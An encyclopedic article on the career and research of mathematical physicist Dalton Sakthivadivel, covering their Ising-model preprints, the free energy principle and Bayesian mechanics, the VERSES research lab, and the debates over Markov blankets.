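# Dalton Sakthivadivel: career and work in mathematical physics and Bayesian mechanics

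## Training at Stony Brook and the route to the free energy principle

Dalton A. R. Sakthivadivel is a mathematical physicist best known for work in Bayesian mechanics, a mathematical treatment of physical systems that look as if they hold beliefs about their surroundings. As of June 2026, the *About and Contact Information* page of their website listed their current post as visiting faculty at the CUNY Graduate Center in New York, under its Einstein Chair in mathematics. The page also listed Stony Brook University, MIT, and a position as lead researcher in the theory group of the VERSES Research Lab from January 2022 to November 2025.

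Most of the available information about Sakthivadivel's time at Stony Brook comes from affiliation lines on papers. A February 2021 preprint lists Sakthivadivel in the Department of Biomedical Engineering, and a January 2022 revision of another preprint lists them in Mathematics and in Physics and Astronomy. *Making and breaking symmetries in mind and life* (Safron, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) lists all three departments alongside VERSES. Neither the papers nor the website gives a degree, dates of study or a department at MIT.

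### The free energy principle and its vocabulary

Karl Friston, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free energy principle. It holds that one can describe any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as if it minimised a quantity called variational free energy. The physicist Sean Carroll, in Preposterous Universe's *Karl Friston on Brains, Predictions, and Free Energy*, introduces the principle as part of a larger set of ideas about the "Bayesian brain". On this view, the brain models the world and predicts what will happen next by Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in.

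The surprisal of a state is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so improbable states have large surprisal. It is about 0.7 for a fair coin landing heads and about 6.9 for an event with one chance in a thousand. A living body keeps to a small set of states, such as a core temperature near 37 °C, and in that sense keeps its surprisal low. Calculating surprisal exactly is usually impractical because it requires summing over every possible cause of an observation, and there can be a great many. Variational free energy is a workable substitute. Calculating it requires a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over causes and the observations they produce, and an approximate belief about which causes are at work. Variational free energy is never smaller than the surprisal, and equals it when the approximate belief matches the exact Bayesian one.

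An agent can reduce free energy by revising its belief to fit what it observes, or by acting to make its observations less surprising. Someone who feels a draught may conclude that the window is open, or may get up and shut it. Active inference describes both perception and action as ways an agent reduces free energy under its generative model. A seminar notice from the University of Oxford (2021) described active inference as relatively little known to mathematicians because it came from neuroscience. Sakthivadivel's later work lies roughly between mathematics and active inference.

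The free energy principle applies only to systems that have an inside and an outside. The Markov blanket between them consists of the boundary states that, once known, make the inside and outside statistically independent. Roughly, someone who knew the full state of a cell's membrane would learn nothing more about its interior by examining the fluid around it. Many versions of the theory also assume a non-equilibrium steady state, in which a system's statistics stay constant while energy or matter keeps flowing through it, as in a river eddy. The principle includes the words "as if" because it doesn't require the eddy to think. On a research page, Sakthivadivel describes the change of viewpoint: "instead of modelling the system, we model the system modelling its environment".

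The other recurring idea in Sakthivadivel's work is an older one, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's maximum entropy principle. Under this principle, someone with incomplete information chooses the probability distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread out, among those that satisfy the known constraints. If all one knows about a die is that it has six faces, each face gets a probability of one sixth. If one also knows that its long-run average is 4.5 rather than the 3.5 of a fair die, the rule gives about 5% to a one and 35% to a six, without adding any assumption beyond that average.

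### Neuroscience at Stony Brook

Sakthivadivel's earliest documented work was in neuroscience. In 2019 PyData, a conference series for users of data-analysis software, listed them as a speaker in Austin and described them as a neuroscience researcher "studying in the Laboratory for Computational Neurodiagnostics". According to Stony Brook University's *Mujica-Parodi Research Lab*, Lilianne Mujica-Parodi of the biomedical engineering department directs that laboratory and applies control engineering and dynamical systems to recordings of human brain activity, aiming to help diagnose neurological and psychiatric disorders.

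In *The cortex in the code*, the Austin talk for a general audience, Sakthivadivel (2019) argued that AI algorithms closely parallel the brain in function and, to some extent, in structure. According to the abstract, the talk would address how neurons and synapses create thought, what the corresponding building blocks of AI are, and whether neuroscience could help people build superintelligent AI. It would also introduce prediction, representation and entropy in both brains and machines. Friston uses these terms too, but they are common in computational neuroscience, and the abstract does not mention the free energy principle.

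### Three preprints on magnets and neurons

In early 2021, Sakthivadivel released three preprints within a few weeks, each applying statistical physics to a system with many interacting parts.

The earliest, *Magnetisation and mean field theory in the Ising model* (Sakthivadivel, 2021), was a tutorial on a model physicists use to study how a metal loses its magnetism when heated. The model is a grid of "spins", each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and heat disrupts this alignment. The model is hard to analyse because every spin depends on its neighbours, which depend on theirs. Mean field theory simplifies the problem by replacing the neighbours with one average influence, the mean field. The tutorial set out to justify this replacement and work out its consequences.

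In the revised text of January 2022 the argument starts from a trial model in which the spins ignore one another and respond only to an effective field, m. A result called the Bogoliubov inequality then says that

F ≤ F₀ + ⟨H − H₀⟩₀

where F is the true free energy of the magnet, F₀ is that of the trial model, and the last term is the average difference in energy between the two, taken over the trial model's states. The right-hand side is the variational free energy. It can never fall below the true value, so the best choice of m is the one that makes it as small as possible. With no outside magnetic field, that choice satisfies m = tanh(T_c m / T), where T is the temperature and T_c the critical temperature. Above T_c the only solution is zero, so there is no magnetism. Below T_c two more solutions appear, one for a magnet pointing up and one for a magnet pointing down.

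This is textbook physics, and Sakthivadivel offered it as such, though some of the presentation was new. They read the magnetisation curve as the line where two surfaces cross. They also conceded that the fluctuations the method ignores become too large to neglect in fewer than four dimensions. Mean field theory therefore describes the tutorial's two-dimensional magnet correctly in qualitative terms but gives inaccurate numbers. On a square grid, it overestimates the critical temperature by about three quarters.

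The next preprint applied the same model to neurons. An artificial neuron passes the sum of its inputs through an activation function, which determines how strongly it responds. Engineers had mostly chosen these functions because they performed well. In *Formalising the Use of the Activation Function in Neural Inference*, Sakthivadivel (2021) asked whether physics could explain why they did. The paper models the membrane of a biological neuron as a grid of ion channels, each assigned +1 if it contains a sodium ion and −1 if it does not. Voltage corresponds to negative temperature. Signals from other cells act as a sudden cooling, and when the cooling passes the critical point, the channels line up like spins in a magnet and the neuron fires. The magnetisation curve gives an S-shaped transition between silence and firing, which is one of the classic activation functions. Measuring how long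 the cell stays "magnetised" after a strong input gives a response that grows almost linearly, close to the rectifier (ReLU) common in deep learning.

The paper gives a physical reason to expect activation functions of roughly the familiar shapes, but it falls well short of establishing Sakthivadivel's claim that artificial networks are realistic simplifications of biological ones if and only if they have such functions. The S-shaped switch is a second curve that he fitted to the magnetisation curve, with its steepness set to 6. The straight line depends on an assumption that the cell "warms up" again at a constant rate. The paper makes no comparison with recordings from real neurons.

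In *Characterising the Non-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Neural Cell*, Sakthivadivel (2021) studied details that the activation function paper had simplified away. A resting neuron stays at about −70 millivolts only because pumps keep expelling the sodium ions that leak in, so its state is steady but far from equilibrium. Sakthivadivel wanted to know how that resting state gives way to a spike, and why the spike has the shape it has. In the model, the pumps act like friction on an oscillator, damping every disturbance while the cell is at rest. At the threshold voltage, the inward rush of ions cancels the friction and the cell begins to oscillate. Over longer times, and after several further approximations, the equations reduce to the Lotka–Volterra equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with the spike consuming a resource and a slower variable allowing it to recover.

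A numerical solution of those equations looks much like a train of spikes around −70 millivolts. The resemblance is weak evidence, since Sakthivadivel picked the parameter values and wrote that their physical or biological meaning was "not yet clear". Of the three preprints, this one is still the closest to Friston's subject matter, because it centers on an open system that holds a steady state by continual exchange with its environment, though the original version does not cite him.

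This work was connected by its method more than by a focus on neurons. In the first post on their blog, a guide to the activation function paper, Sakthivadivel (2021) described a broader mission to put theories of complex systems, such as machine learning and neuroscience, on an axiomatic footing.

### University College London and the special issue

In March 2021 Sakthivadivel spoke at the Theoretical Neurobiology meeting at University College London, Friston's own university. The talk, *Constructing Solutions to Arbitrary Diffusion Processes Using Higher Geometry and Maximum Calibre* (Sakthivadivel, 2021), addressed a problem in the theory of partial differential equations, which is how to construct solutions for diffusion processes, in which something spreads at random, when no general method exists. It proposed adapting Jaynes's maximum calibre, which extends the maximum entropy rule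 from the states of a system to its whole histories. Judging by its abstract, the talk was not about the free energy principle, so Sakthivadivel's work drew on Jaynes before it visibly drew on Friston. Sakthivadivel's *Talks, Lectures, and Presentations* also lists, from the following months, a short keynote on brain modelling for neurology and psychiatry and a poster that used maximum calibre to explain why deep learning succeeds.

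Friston's principle becomes prominent in a September 2021 blog post, where Sakthivadivel (2021) wrote that a "re-axiomatisation" of it was exactly the kind of problem they found interesting. They wrote that the principle extends older variational ideas in statistical physics and that it ought to be possible to connect it with objects mathematical physicists already understand well. The occasion for the post was a journal special issue, "Making and Breaking Symmetries in Mind and Life", which Sakthivadivel was planning with Adam Safron, Michael Levin, Adeel Razi, Zahra Sheikhbahaee and Magnus Bein. Safron, the lead editor, drew up its list of questions.

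In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws governing a system the same. For example, flipping every spin in the Ising magnet leaves its energy unchanged. But a cooled magnet has to end up pointing one way or the other, which physicists call symmetry breaking. Sakthivadivel justified the issue by arguing that symmetries organise most of fundamental physics and that symmetry breaking accounts for much of the world's variety, including phase transitions and life, so researchers should look for both in biology too.

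The editors first planned the issue for *Symmetry*, an MDPI journal. The call for papers, *Making and Breaking Symmetries in Mind and Life*, by Safron, Levin and colleagues, gave a deadline of 15 February 2022. That month Sakthivadivel amended the blog post to say that the issue would go to the Royal Society instead, without giving the reason. The issue appeared in the society's journal *Interface Focus* in 2023. In an interview with the Royal Society (2023), Safron said that the contributors discuss arrows of time in physics and neuroscience, and how biophysical systems align themselves to the world and potentially model it.

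### From the magnet to Friston's principle

By February 2022 Sakthivadivel had joined VERSES and had written down how the magnet and the principle connect. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *2 MFT 4 ME*, showed that the Bogoliubov inequality is, in different notation, the bound that statisticians use in variational inference, the method of replacing an intractable probability distribution with the nearest manageable one. The free energy principle rests on the same bound. With temperature set to one, the parts match up like this:

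| In the Ising magnet | In Bayesian inference |
|---|---|
| Energy of an arrangement of spins | Negative logarithm of the generative model's probability for a cause together with the observation |
| True free energy | Surprisal of the observation |
| Trial model with independent spins | Approximate belief about the causes |
| Effective field m | Adjustable parameters of that belief |

Choosing m to minimise the magnet's variational free energy is thus the same mathematical operation as adjusting a belief to minimise free energy under a generative model. Sakthivadivel warned that minimising this upper bound does not lower the magnet's true free energy, but only closes the gap between the two. The analogy stops there, because an agent in active inference can also lower the surprisal itself by acting to change its observations, and the physicist's trial model has no equivalent.

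The correspondence was not new. *An Idiosyncratic Journey Beyond Mean Field Theory* (2001) had already offered "translations" between the mean field theories of physicists and computer scientists, using free energy to connect them. The correspondence also does not settle whether the free energy in Friston's principle is physical in any sense. In the December 2022 revision of the activation function paper, Sakthivadivel cited work by Takuya Isomura and Friston on cultured neurons that minimise variational free energy as they learn, and wrote that it is controversial whether the link to thermodynamic free energy is physical or only an analogy.

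The mathematical link comes from Sakthivadivel's own account, but the idea that work on magnets led them to Friston is an inference. It appears in neither blog post, though the shared mathematics and the order of the dates make it plausible, and the London seminar may have mattered just as much. Their subject changed quickly. In March 2022 they returned to the same seminar with *Towards a geometry and analysis for Bayesian mechanics* (2022), a talk intended to connect maximum entropy explicitly to the free energy principle. Its abstract also describes a force that holds a Markov blanket in place.

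## The VERSES years and the main co-authors

By the time of that March 2022 talk, Sakthivadivel had been at VERSES for about two months. VERSES AI is a publicly traded company that based its research on active inference. VERSES (2026) described its main product, Genius, as a platform that gives businesses predictions and decisions under uncertainty.

Sakthivadivel (2022) listed 15 members of the company's research lab in November 2022, including themselves. VERSES and the Spatial Web Foundation funded the lab, which had a base in Los Angeles. Most members also had university affiliations, in subjects from electrical engineering to philosophy, and the lab kept close ties with groups at Sussex, University College London (UCL), Tufts and Strathclyde.

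As the theory group's lead researcher, Sakthivadivel produced much of the lab's mathematical physics in 2022. Their page about the lab lists three selected papers under mathematical physics, two of which they wrote alone. Sakthivadivel also names four former supervisees: Lancelot Da Costa, Marco Perin, Francesco Sacco and Toby St Clere Smithe. The four include postdocs in the theory group, whom Sakthivadivel co-supervised with Friston. Michael Levin of Tufts, who had helped plan the special issue on symmetries, co-supervised Sacco.

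### The main co-authors

Sakthivadivel posted at least 16 preprints between March 2022 and July 2025. He wrote seven of them alone. Maxwell Ramstead, who worked at both VERSES and UCL, co-wrote six of the other nine, and Friston co-wrote five.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel were equal first authors of *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), the lab's long statement of the theory. With Friston they also wrote a philosophical paper on whether the free energy principle involves confusing a model with the thing it models. In 2024 the three replaced that paper with one on generative models in statistical mechanics.

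Da Costa and Conor Heins both worked on *On Bayesian Mechanics* and on a paper about "strange" particles with Friston. Da Costa was then at Imperial College London and UCL, and is not on the lab's 2022 list of members. Heins, who is on the list, came from the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior and also co-wrote the lab's white paper on AI.

Mahault Albarracin, a computer scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, also co-wrote the white paper and worked with Sakthivadivel on a 2025 paper about resilience. A VERSES research round-up lists another paper by the two, which presents a mathematical framework for active inference agents. Their co-authors on that paper include Adam Safron and Zahra Sheikhbahaee, who were both in the group that planned the special issue.

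Members of the lab held different views of Friston's principle. Three of them, Christopher Buckley, Beren Millidge and Alexander Tschantz, had co-written an article questioning how widely the principle's physics applies. In spring 2022, Sakthivadivel, Ramstead, Heins and Da Costa all published comments on the article.

### Path integrals and strange particles

Much of the recent work on the free energy principle had used the probability of finding a system in each of its possible states. This approach normally assumes a non-equilibrium steady state, in which those probabilities stay constant. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues instead assigned probabilities to whole paths, the complete courses a system could take over some period. They no longer had to assume a steady state, but they still had to assume that the rules of motion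 stay fixed over that period.

Their starting point is a standard equation for motion with noise:

ẋ = f(x) + ω

Here ẋ is the rate at which the system's state x changes, f(x) is its flow, meaning how it would move without noise, and ω is random noise. For a leaf on a stream, the flow is the current and the noise is gusts of wind. The surprisal of a path grows with the square of the noise needed to produce it, apart from a constant and a correction for how the flow spreads out. A push two standard deviations from zero adds 2 to the surprisal, making the path about seven times less probable. The most probable path, which physicists call the path of least action, is the one the leaf would follow if only the current moved it.

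A "particle" in this theory is anything with a Markov blanket, which consists of sensory and active states. External states can influence the sensory states but not the active or internal ones. Internal states can influence the active states but not the sensory or external ones. In a single cell, the sensory states would be those of the surface membrane, and the active states would be those of the protein filaments beneath it.

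Once the path of the blanket is known, there is a most probable path for the inside and a probability distribution over paths for the outside. Friston and colleagues pair the two and treat the internal path as encoding a belief about the external one. Free energy then takes the form

F = D + L

where L is the surprisal of the particle's own path and D measures how far the encoded belief is from the exact Bayesian one. By definition the most probable internal path encodes the exact belief, so D is zero there, and the path that minimises surprisal also minimises free energy.

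The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the definition. The harder step is a conjecture that no two blanket paths share the same most probable internal path. If two did, a single internal path might have to encode two different beliefs. The authors argue that maps between infinite-dimensional spaces of paths are typically one-to-one. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it for any particular system. They also grant that an observer cannot measure internal states, and so can say only that a particle looks as if it is making inferences.

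The paper then sorts particles into kinds. An inert particle has no active states, so nothing that happens inside it shows on the outside. The paper's example is the interior of a black hole, where nobody could ever find out whether free energy was being minimised. An active particle has active states and can affect its surroundings.

Particles also differ in how much noise affects them. Random fluctuations push a dissipative particle off its most probable path. A conservative particle is an active particle whose fluctuations average out, as they very nearly do in large objects, and so it follows the path of least action. For conservative particles, the surprisal of the internal and active paths equals a quantity called expected free energy:

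expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

Cost is the surprisal of what the particle senses. A conservative particle therefore looks as if it seeks out the sensations it prefers while also trying to learn about its surroundings. Here, a particle's preferred sensations are only the ones it typically has.

Strange particles are conservative particles whose active states, unlike those of ordinary particles, have no direct influence on their internal states. The internal states register the particle's actions only through their effects on its senses, so they have to infer what the particle is doing as well as what is happening around it. The authors give the example of a fish that an observer sees searching for food. As they describe it, the fish believes that something is carrying it through the water to its food, and its movements make the belief come true. They suggest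 that strange particles may be the right kind of particle for describing agents.

They illustrate this with two simulations. In one, an agent with a jointed arm expects its finger to be drawn to a series of points, and the arm fulfils the expectation by producing something like handwriting. The expectations change according to the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey equations, which Sakthivadivel had reached in 2021 from a model of a neuron. In the other, an agent looks at a picture of a face and must work out whether it is upright, inverted or rotated. It makes eight eye movements, choosing each for the information it expects to gain, and tends not to return to the spot it has just inspected. Both simulations draw on Friston's work from 2011 and 2012. The simulations show that the equations can produce lifelike behaviour, but they do not test whether real animals are strange particles.

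The paper appeared in *Physics of Life Reviews* in 2023. According to its contributions statement, all seven authors helped design and write it, so Sakthivadivel's part cannot be isolated. Sakthivadivel's influence is clearest where the paper cites two of their 2022 papers in describing the free energy principle as the counterpart of Jaynes's maximum entropy and maximum calibre principles.

### *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence*

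In December 2022 the lab applied active inference to the future of AI in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), which set out a research programme for the next decade and beyond. VERSES funded the work, and the journal *Collective Intelligence* published it in 2024. The 20 authors include the company's founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes. Sakthivadivel is listed eleventh, so the paper's claims are best attributed to the group.

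The authors define intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a generative model of the world one senses, which they call "self-evidencing". A model has more evidence when it gives a higher probability to what the system observes, so gathering evidence means lowering surprisal. A system can do this by perceiving, acting, or learning, which means adjusting the model itself. An intelligent system in this sense is also curious, because it must resolve uncertainty. The authors treat Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, as a special case where the system has a precise preference for one outcome and almost none among the rest.

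This definition is very broad. The authors apply it at every scale, "from rocks to rockstars", and write that the inside of a rock in some sense "knows" that its surroundings are below the rock's melting point. They do not count rocks as agents. But if everything that persists gathers evidence for its own existence, self-evidencing cannot by itself separate intelligent systems from the rest, and most of that work falls to the stages the authors add:

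| Stage | What the system does | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | Turns inputs into outputs that optimise a fixed value or cost, like the leading AI of 2022 | Already reached |
| S1, sentient | Updates beliefs and plans, seeking both information and preferred outcomes | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it would come to believe after acting | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Takes the perspective of its users and of other AI systems | 2 years |
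| S4, shared | Emerges from many S3 systems and people interacting in a network | 8 years |

The authors use "sentient" to mean responsive to sensory impressions, and say it does not mean conscious. They match S2 to what most people call artificial general intelligence, and S4 roughly to superintelligence. Counted from December 2022, their timeframes put S2 at the end of 2023 and S4 at the end of 2030. These dates are hard to check because the authors do not specify whether reaching a stage takes only a working prototype or large-scale use. They rate the theory behind all four later stages as "established". For S4 they cite four papers, three of which had authors from the lab.

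The authors expected superintelligence to come from a network because agents can pool evidence. They imagined someone feeling around a dark room and slowly working out, from a tail, some legs and a trunk, that it contains an elephant. Six people calling out what they feel would get there sooner, but only if they shared a language and concepts such as "trunk". The authors thought AI systems had nothing comparable. Almost all the systems used lists of numbers internally, but each had learned its own way of dividing up the world. The authors also doubted that unmodified English could fill the gap, since programs trained to write prompts for language models often produced nonsense strings that worked anyway.

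They therefore proposed a shared "hyper-spatial modelling language" and a protocol for exchanging messages in it. Each message would specify a belief, its uncertainty, the part of the shared model it concerned, and the location it came from. An agent would attend to the messages it expected to learn most from. As an example, the authors pointed to the Spatial Web standards, which a working group of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, was then developing. The Spatial Web Foundation helped fund the lab, which gave the authors an interest in recommending the standards.

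Friston and colleagues treat alignment, the problem of making an AI system's values fit human ones, as part of a wider capacity for sympathy. Agents that share parts of their generative models can take one another's perspective and coordinate. They also warn against too much agreement, which could eliminate a healthy diversity of views, and against relationships like those of predators and prey. They expect that people could query a system's explicit model and inspect its inferences, and so find and correct biases that a "black box" would hide.

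They offer no experiment to support these claims, and their argument that sympathy leads to safety is incomplete. A system can understand someone's perspective well without sharing their goals. In active inference, preferences are part of the generative model, so agents that shared that part would have common goals, but the authors do not explain how a designer could ensure this.

They are more cautious about governance. They write that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, and that AI can entrench existing hierarchies of power. They conclude that narrowly technical means cannot resolve these problems, and that some combination of social policy, government regulation and ethical norms will probably be necessary. VERSES called the paper the foundation of its research but was less guarded, claiming on a page still online in April 2026 that its safeguards "prevent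 misalignment".

On the lab page, Sakthivadivel wrote briefly that the paper sets out "our position" on the importance of new machine learning theory inspired by neuroscience and physics. Sakthivadivel was endorsing the paper's position on learning theory on behalf of the lab, and did not give an individual view there of the timeframes, the safety claims or the case for regulation.

### Departure and the end of the company's AI research

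Sakthivadivel's post at VERSES ended in November 2025, according to Sakthivadivel's website, which gives no reason. On 3 November, VERSES (2025) announced staff cuts and a financing agreement with a notional value of 14 million Canadian dollars. The timing does not establish why Sakthivadivel left.

In January 2026 VERSES cut its headcount by about half, and in February VERSES (2026) announced that René and Mapes had resigned for personal reasons. On 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development, citing its limited capital and the time the work would take to bring in revenue. It had also accepted Friston's resignation as chief science officer.

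## The mathematics of Bayesian mechanics and the disputes over it

Most of Sakthivadivel's mathematical work on the free energy principle dates from the spring and summer of 2022. In April Sakthivadivel posted *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics*, a paper with the same title as the March talk. Its central claim is that Friston's principle and Jaynes's are equivalent, in that a system performing approximate Bayesian inference is also maximising entropy under a constraint.

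### Free energy and constrained entropy

A constraint here is a function J(x) that gives each state x a cost, together with a required value for the average cost. For a human body, the cost might grow as temperature strays from 37 °C. Among all the distributions with the required average, the one with the greatest entropy is

p(x) = e^(−λJ(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ is a number that depends on the required average. Taking the negative logarithm gives the surprisal:

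−ln p(x) = λJ(x) + ln Z

When λ is positive, costly states are therefore surprising ones. Now suppose someone does not know p and tries another distribution, q. The free energy of q is

F(q) = ⟨λJ⟩ − S(q) + ln Z

where ⟨λJ⟩ is the average of λJ under q, and S(q) is the entropy of q. With no observation involved, the lowest possible free energy is zero, and only q = p reaches it. Minimising free energy thus leads back to the maximum entropy distribution.

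As an illustration, let J(x) = x² and require an average of 4. The result is a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on zero with a variance of 4, and λ is 1/8. A state at x = 6 has a surprisal 4.5 higher than the state at the centre, so its probability density is about 90 times lower. Three trial Gaussians centred on zero compare like this:

| Variance of the trial | Average of λJ | Entropy | Free energy |
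|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 1.42 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.11 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.125 | 2.52 | 0.22 |

The narrow trial distribution has a low cost but too little entropy, while the wide one has more entropy, but not enough to offset its higher cost.

Sakthivadivel applied this reasoning to both sides of the Markov blanket. Theorem 4.1 concerns the belief that internal states encode about external states. If each external state is penalised by its surprisal given the blanket, the best belief under the constraint is the exact Bayesian one. Sakthivadivel called this half of the equivalence "a bit trivial", since it mostly amounts to flipping a sign and maximising instead of minimising.

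The step that Sakthivadivel presented as a contribution is in Theorem 4.2, where he reverses the problem and considers how the system looks from outside. An observer assigns probabilities to the internal states, requiring only that the average internal state correspond to the average state of the surroundings. According to the theorem, the observer's maximum entropy distribution describes the system if and only if the system's average surprisal has the value set by this correspondence.

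Sakthivadivel's example is a stone on a beach, which the sun warms by day and the breeze cools at night. An observer who knows how the sun and breeze are affecting the surface can work out the expected temperature inside, and the stone remains a stone at all those temperatures. If the heat became strong enough to melt it, the states of its surface would be very surprising under the observer's model, and the observer would need a new one.

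The result requires a steady state, and each expected internal state must correspond to a different expected external state. Theorem 4.2 is also stated too strongly, because it sets an average surprisal equal to an average state. The proof uses an exponential distribution, for which the average surprisal is one plus the logarithm of the mean, or about 1.7 when the mean is 2. The two quantities match only if one leaves out λ and the constant ln Z. The proof therefore supports a correspondence between constraints and surprisal, but not an equality.

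### The gauge-theory reading

The same paper describes constraints in the language of gauge theory, which physicists use for electromagnetism and other forces. A gauge is a free choice in how to describe a system. For example, a hiker can measure height from sea level or from the valley floor, and the climb is the same height either way. Gauge theories specify how descriptions change when that choice varies from place to place.

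In Sakthivadivel's version, the constraint acts as the gauge and the probability distribution acts as matter. Jaynes's rule has the same form for every constraint, but the resulting distribution depends on which one is chosen. In gauge theory, parallel transport carries a quantity from one point to the next. Here it carries the probability density from state to state, reducing it in proportion wherever the constrained quantity rises. Starting from the centre of the Gaussian in the illustration, this procedure would draw the whole bell curve.

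This adds a geometric picture of how a system moves, in which the constraint is a landscape. In simple diffusion, the landscape acts as a potential that guides the random paths towards states where the potential is low. Sakthivadivel also uses the geometry to separate motion that follows the constraint from motion that departs from it.

The analogy is imperfect because a change of gauge in electromagnetism has no measurable effect, whereas a change of constraint alters how often each state occurs. Sakthivadivel wrote that the theory shares a mathematical structure with physical field theories but need not share all their physical features.

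### Three kinds of Bayesian mechanics

In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and their co-authors sorted the existing applications of the free energy principle into three kinds. They differ in what the internal states keep up with:

- **Mode-matching:** the most likely internal state corresponds to the most likely external state, and neither changes over time.
- **Mode-tracking:** the most likely external state moves, and the most likely internal state moves with it.
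- **Path-tracking:** the beliefs are about whole trajectories. This kind includes active inference, and the paper on strange particles belongs to it.

Sakthivadivel compared the scheme to classical mechanics. The principle of least action leads to Newton's laws, which take different forms for planets, fluids and falling stones. In the same way, the free energy principle is supposed to lead to different mechanical theories for different systems. In a 2022 post on their blog, *Classical Physics for the Bayesian Mechanic (Bayesian Mechanics III)*, Sakthivadivel conceded that the theory appeared to lack examples but added that this wasn't quite true.

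In *A Worked Example of the Bayesian Mechanics of Classical Objects*, Sakthivadivel (2022) applied Bayesian mechanics to the simplest objects in physics. The internal state is the position of a particle, the external states are whatever pushes or pulls on it, and the force serves as a sensory state. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that a force is not strictly a state of the particle, but it still acts as a Markov blanket because anyone who knows the force can work out the motion without knowing what produced the force.

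The calculation then constrains the average position to be the one that Newton's second law gives for the force, and the variance around it to be zero. If the variance is instead fixed above zero, the maximum entropy rule gives a Gaussian centred on Newton's path. As the variance shrinks towards zero, the Gaussian narrows until only that path has any probability, which is what Sakthivadivel means by calling a classical object's beliefs "infinitely precise".

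A stone lying on the ground is an example of mode-matching. Gravity and the push of the ground cancel, so its mode, or most likely position, stays fixed. A stone dropped from 4.91 metres tracks a moving mode for about one second, then returns to matching a fixed one when it lands. A satellite never settles, and Sakthivadivel describes it as endlessly chasing its mode.

The example shows that the formalism is consistent with classical physics, but it does not derive classical physics from anything simpler, since it assumes Newton's second law as a constraint. Sakthivadivel raised this worry in the paper and answered it with quantum mechanics, where Ehrenfest's theorem of 1927 relates the average acceleration of a particle to the average force on it. This answer is only partial, because the average force equals the force at the average position only in special cases, such as a particle on an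 ideal spring. Otherwise, the two are approximately equal when the particle's position is sharply defined. The paper also mislabels Newton's third law, that every force meets an equal and opposite one, as his first.

### How common are Markov blankets?

All of this assumes that the system has a Markov blanket. Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley questioned that assumption in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, the article that drew comments from several members of the VERSES lab. They examined very simple systems, with linear equations, weak coupling and random noise, and found that the principle's conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters. They also objected to a step in the argument that equates the motion of a system's average state with the average of its motions.

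In a published comment, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that the critics' derivations were "largely correct" on two points but denied that they were fatal. Sakthivadivel conceded that a state-based version of the principle is the wrong tool for certain simple systems, but conjectured that a path-based version would restore the principle's explanatory power across a broad range of physics. The concession is substantial because Sakthivadivel had just shown that the state-based version is equivalent to constrained maximum entropy. *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (2026) still distinguishes paths from states, with separate sections on boundaries between paths and on independence at a fixed time.

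Another reply came from Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa, who looked at when a blanket appears. Two variables are uncoupled if neither directly affects how the other moves. It is tempting to conclude that they are also statistically independent once one knows the variables between them, and in networks without feedback loops that is right. With feedback, it can fail. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) derived the extra condition for a linear system. If an internal variable μ does not affect the motion of an external variable η, the two are independent given the rest exactly when

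Σ Qηt Htμ = 0

where the sum runs over every variable t other than η. H measures how strongly two variables depend on each other statistically. Q measures circulation, the part of the flow that goes round in loops, like water round a drain, without heading towards more probable states. At equilibrium there is no circulation, so every term is zero and the blanket follows. Living things are not at equilibrium, and for them the terms have to vanish or cancel.

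Heins and Da Costa thus agreed with the critics that missing connections do not in general produce a blanket. But they expected the sum to vanish in large systems where most entries in Q and H are zero, since two long lists of mostly zeros rarely have non-zero entries in the same places.

Friston's sparse coupling conjecture is the stronger claim that missing connections do imply a Markov blanket in all sufficiently large, non-linear systems with a steady state. If the conjecture is right, the critics' simple systems are exceptions and blankets are nearly everywhere in nature.

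### Weak Markov blankets

In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (2022), Sakthivadivel set out to prove a weakened form of the conjecture. Sakthivadivel argues that perfect separation is too strict a requirement, because a body constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings and remains a body as long as certain essential variables stay under control. A system therefore has a weak Markov blanket if Heins and Da Costa's sum is small, even if it is not zero.

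The proof treats the terms of the sum as random numbers. It divides the sum by the largest value it could take and calls the result X. For a system with n variables, the probability that X is larger than some threshold ε, in either direction, satisfies

P(|X| > ε) < 2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

With a threshold of 0.1 and 1,001 variables, that probability is below 1.4% for any one pair of internal and external variables. A whole system has many pairs, and a useful guarantee for all of them together requires more variables. If a third of the variables are internal and a third external, the guarantee is uninformative at 1,001 variables, but at 5,001 the chance that at least one pair exceeds the threshold is below one in ten thousand.

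The result requires the system to have a steady state and to separate fast processes from slow ones, so that brief exchanges with the environment average out. The terms of the sum must also be limited in size, average zero, and be independent or nearly so. Sakthivadivel justifies the zero average by arguing on physical grounds that most internal variables do not interact with most external ones on any timescale that matters. This is plausible for a cell or a stone, but he does not check it against a particular system. Another theorem extends the result to some non-linear systems under additional conditions.

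Dividing the sum by its largest possible value raises a deeper difficulty. The average of many independent random terms gets smaller as their number grows, but the sum usually gets larger. Ten thousand terms of plus or minus one typically add up to about 100, which is 1% of the maximum. Heins and Da Costa's condition is about the sum, so a small X does not by itself mean that the inside and outside are close to independent. That requires most of the individual terms to be zero or very small, which the physical argument was meant to show. Sakthivadivel acknowledges in the closing remarks that the proof establishes only "relative" blanketedness.

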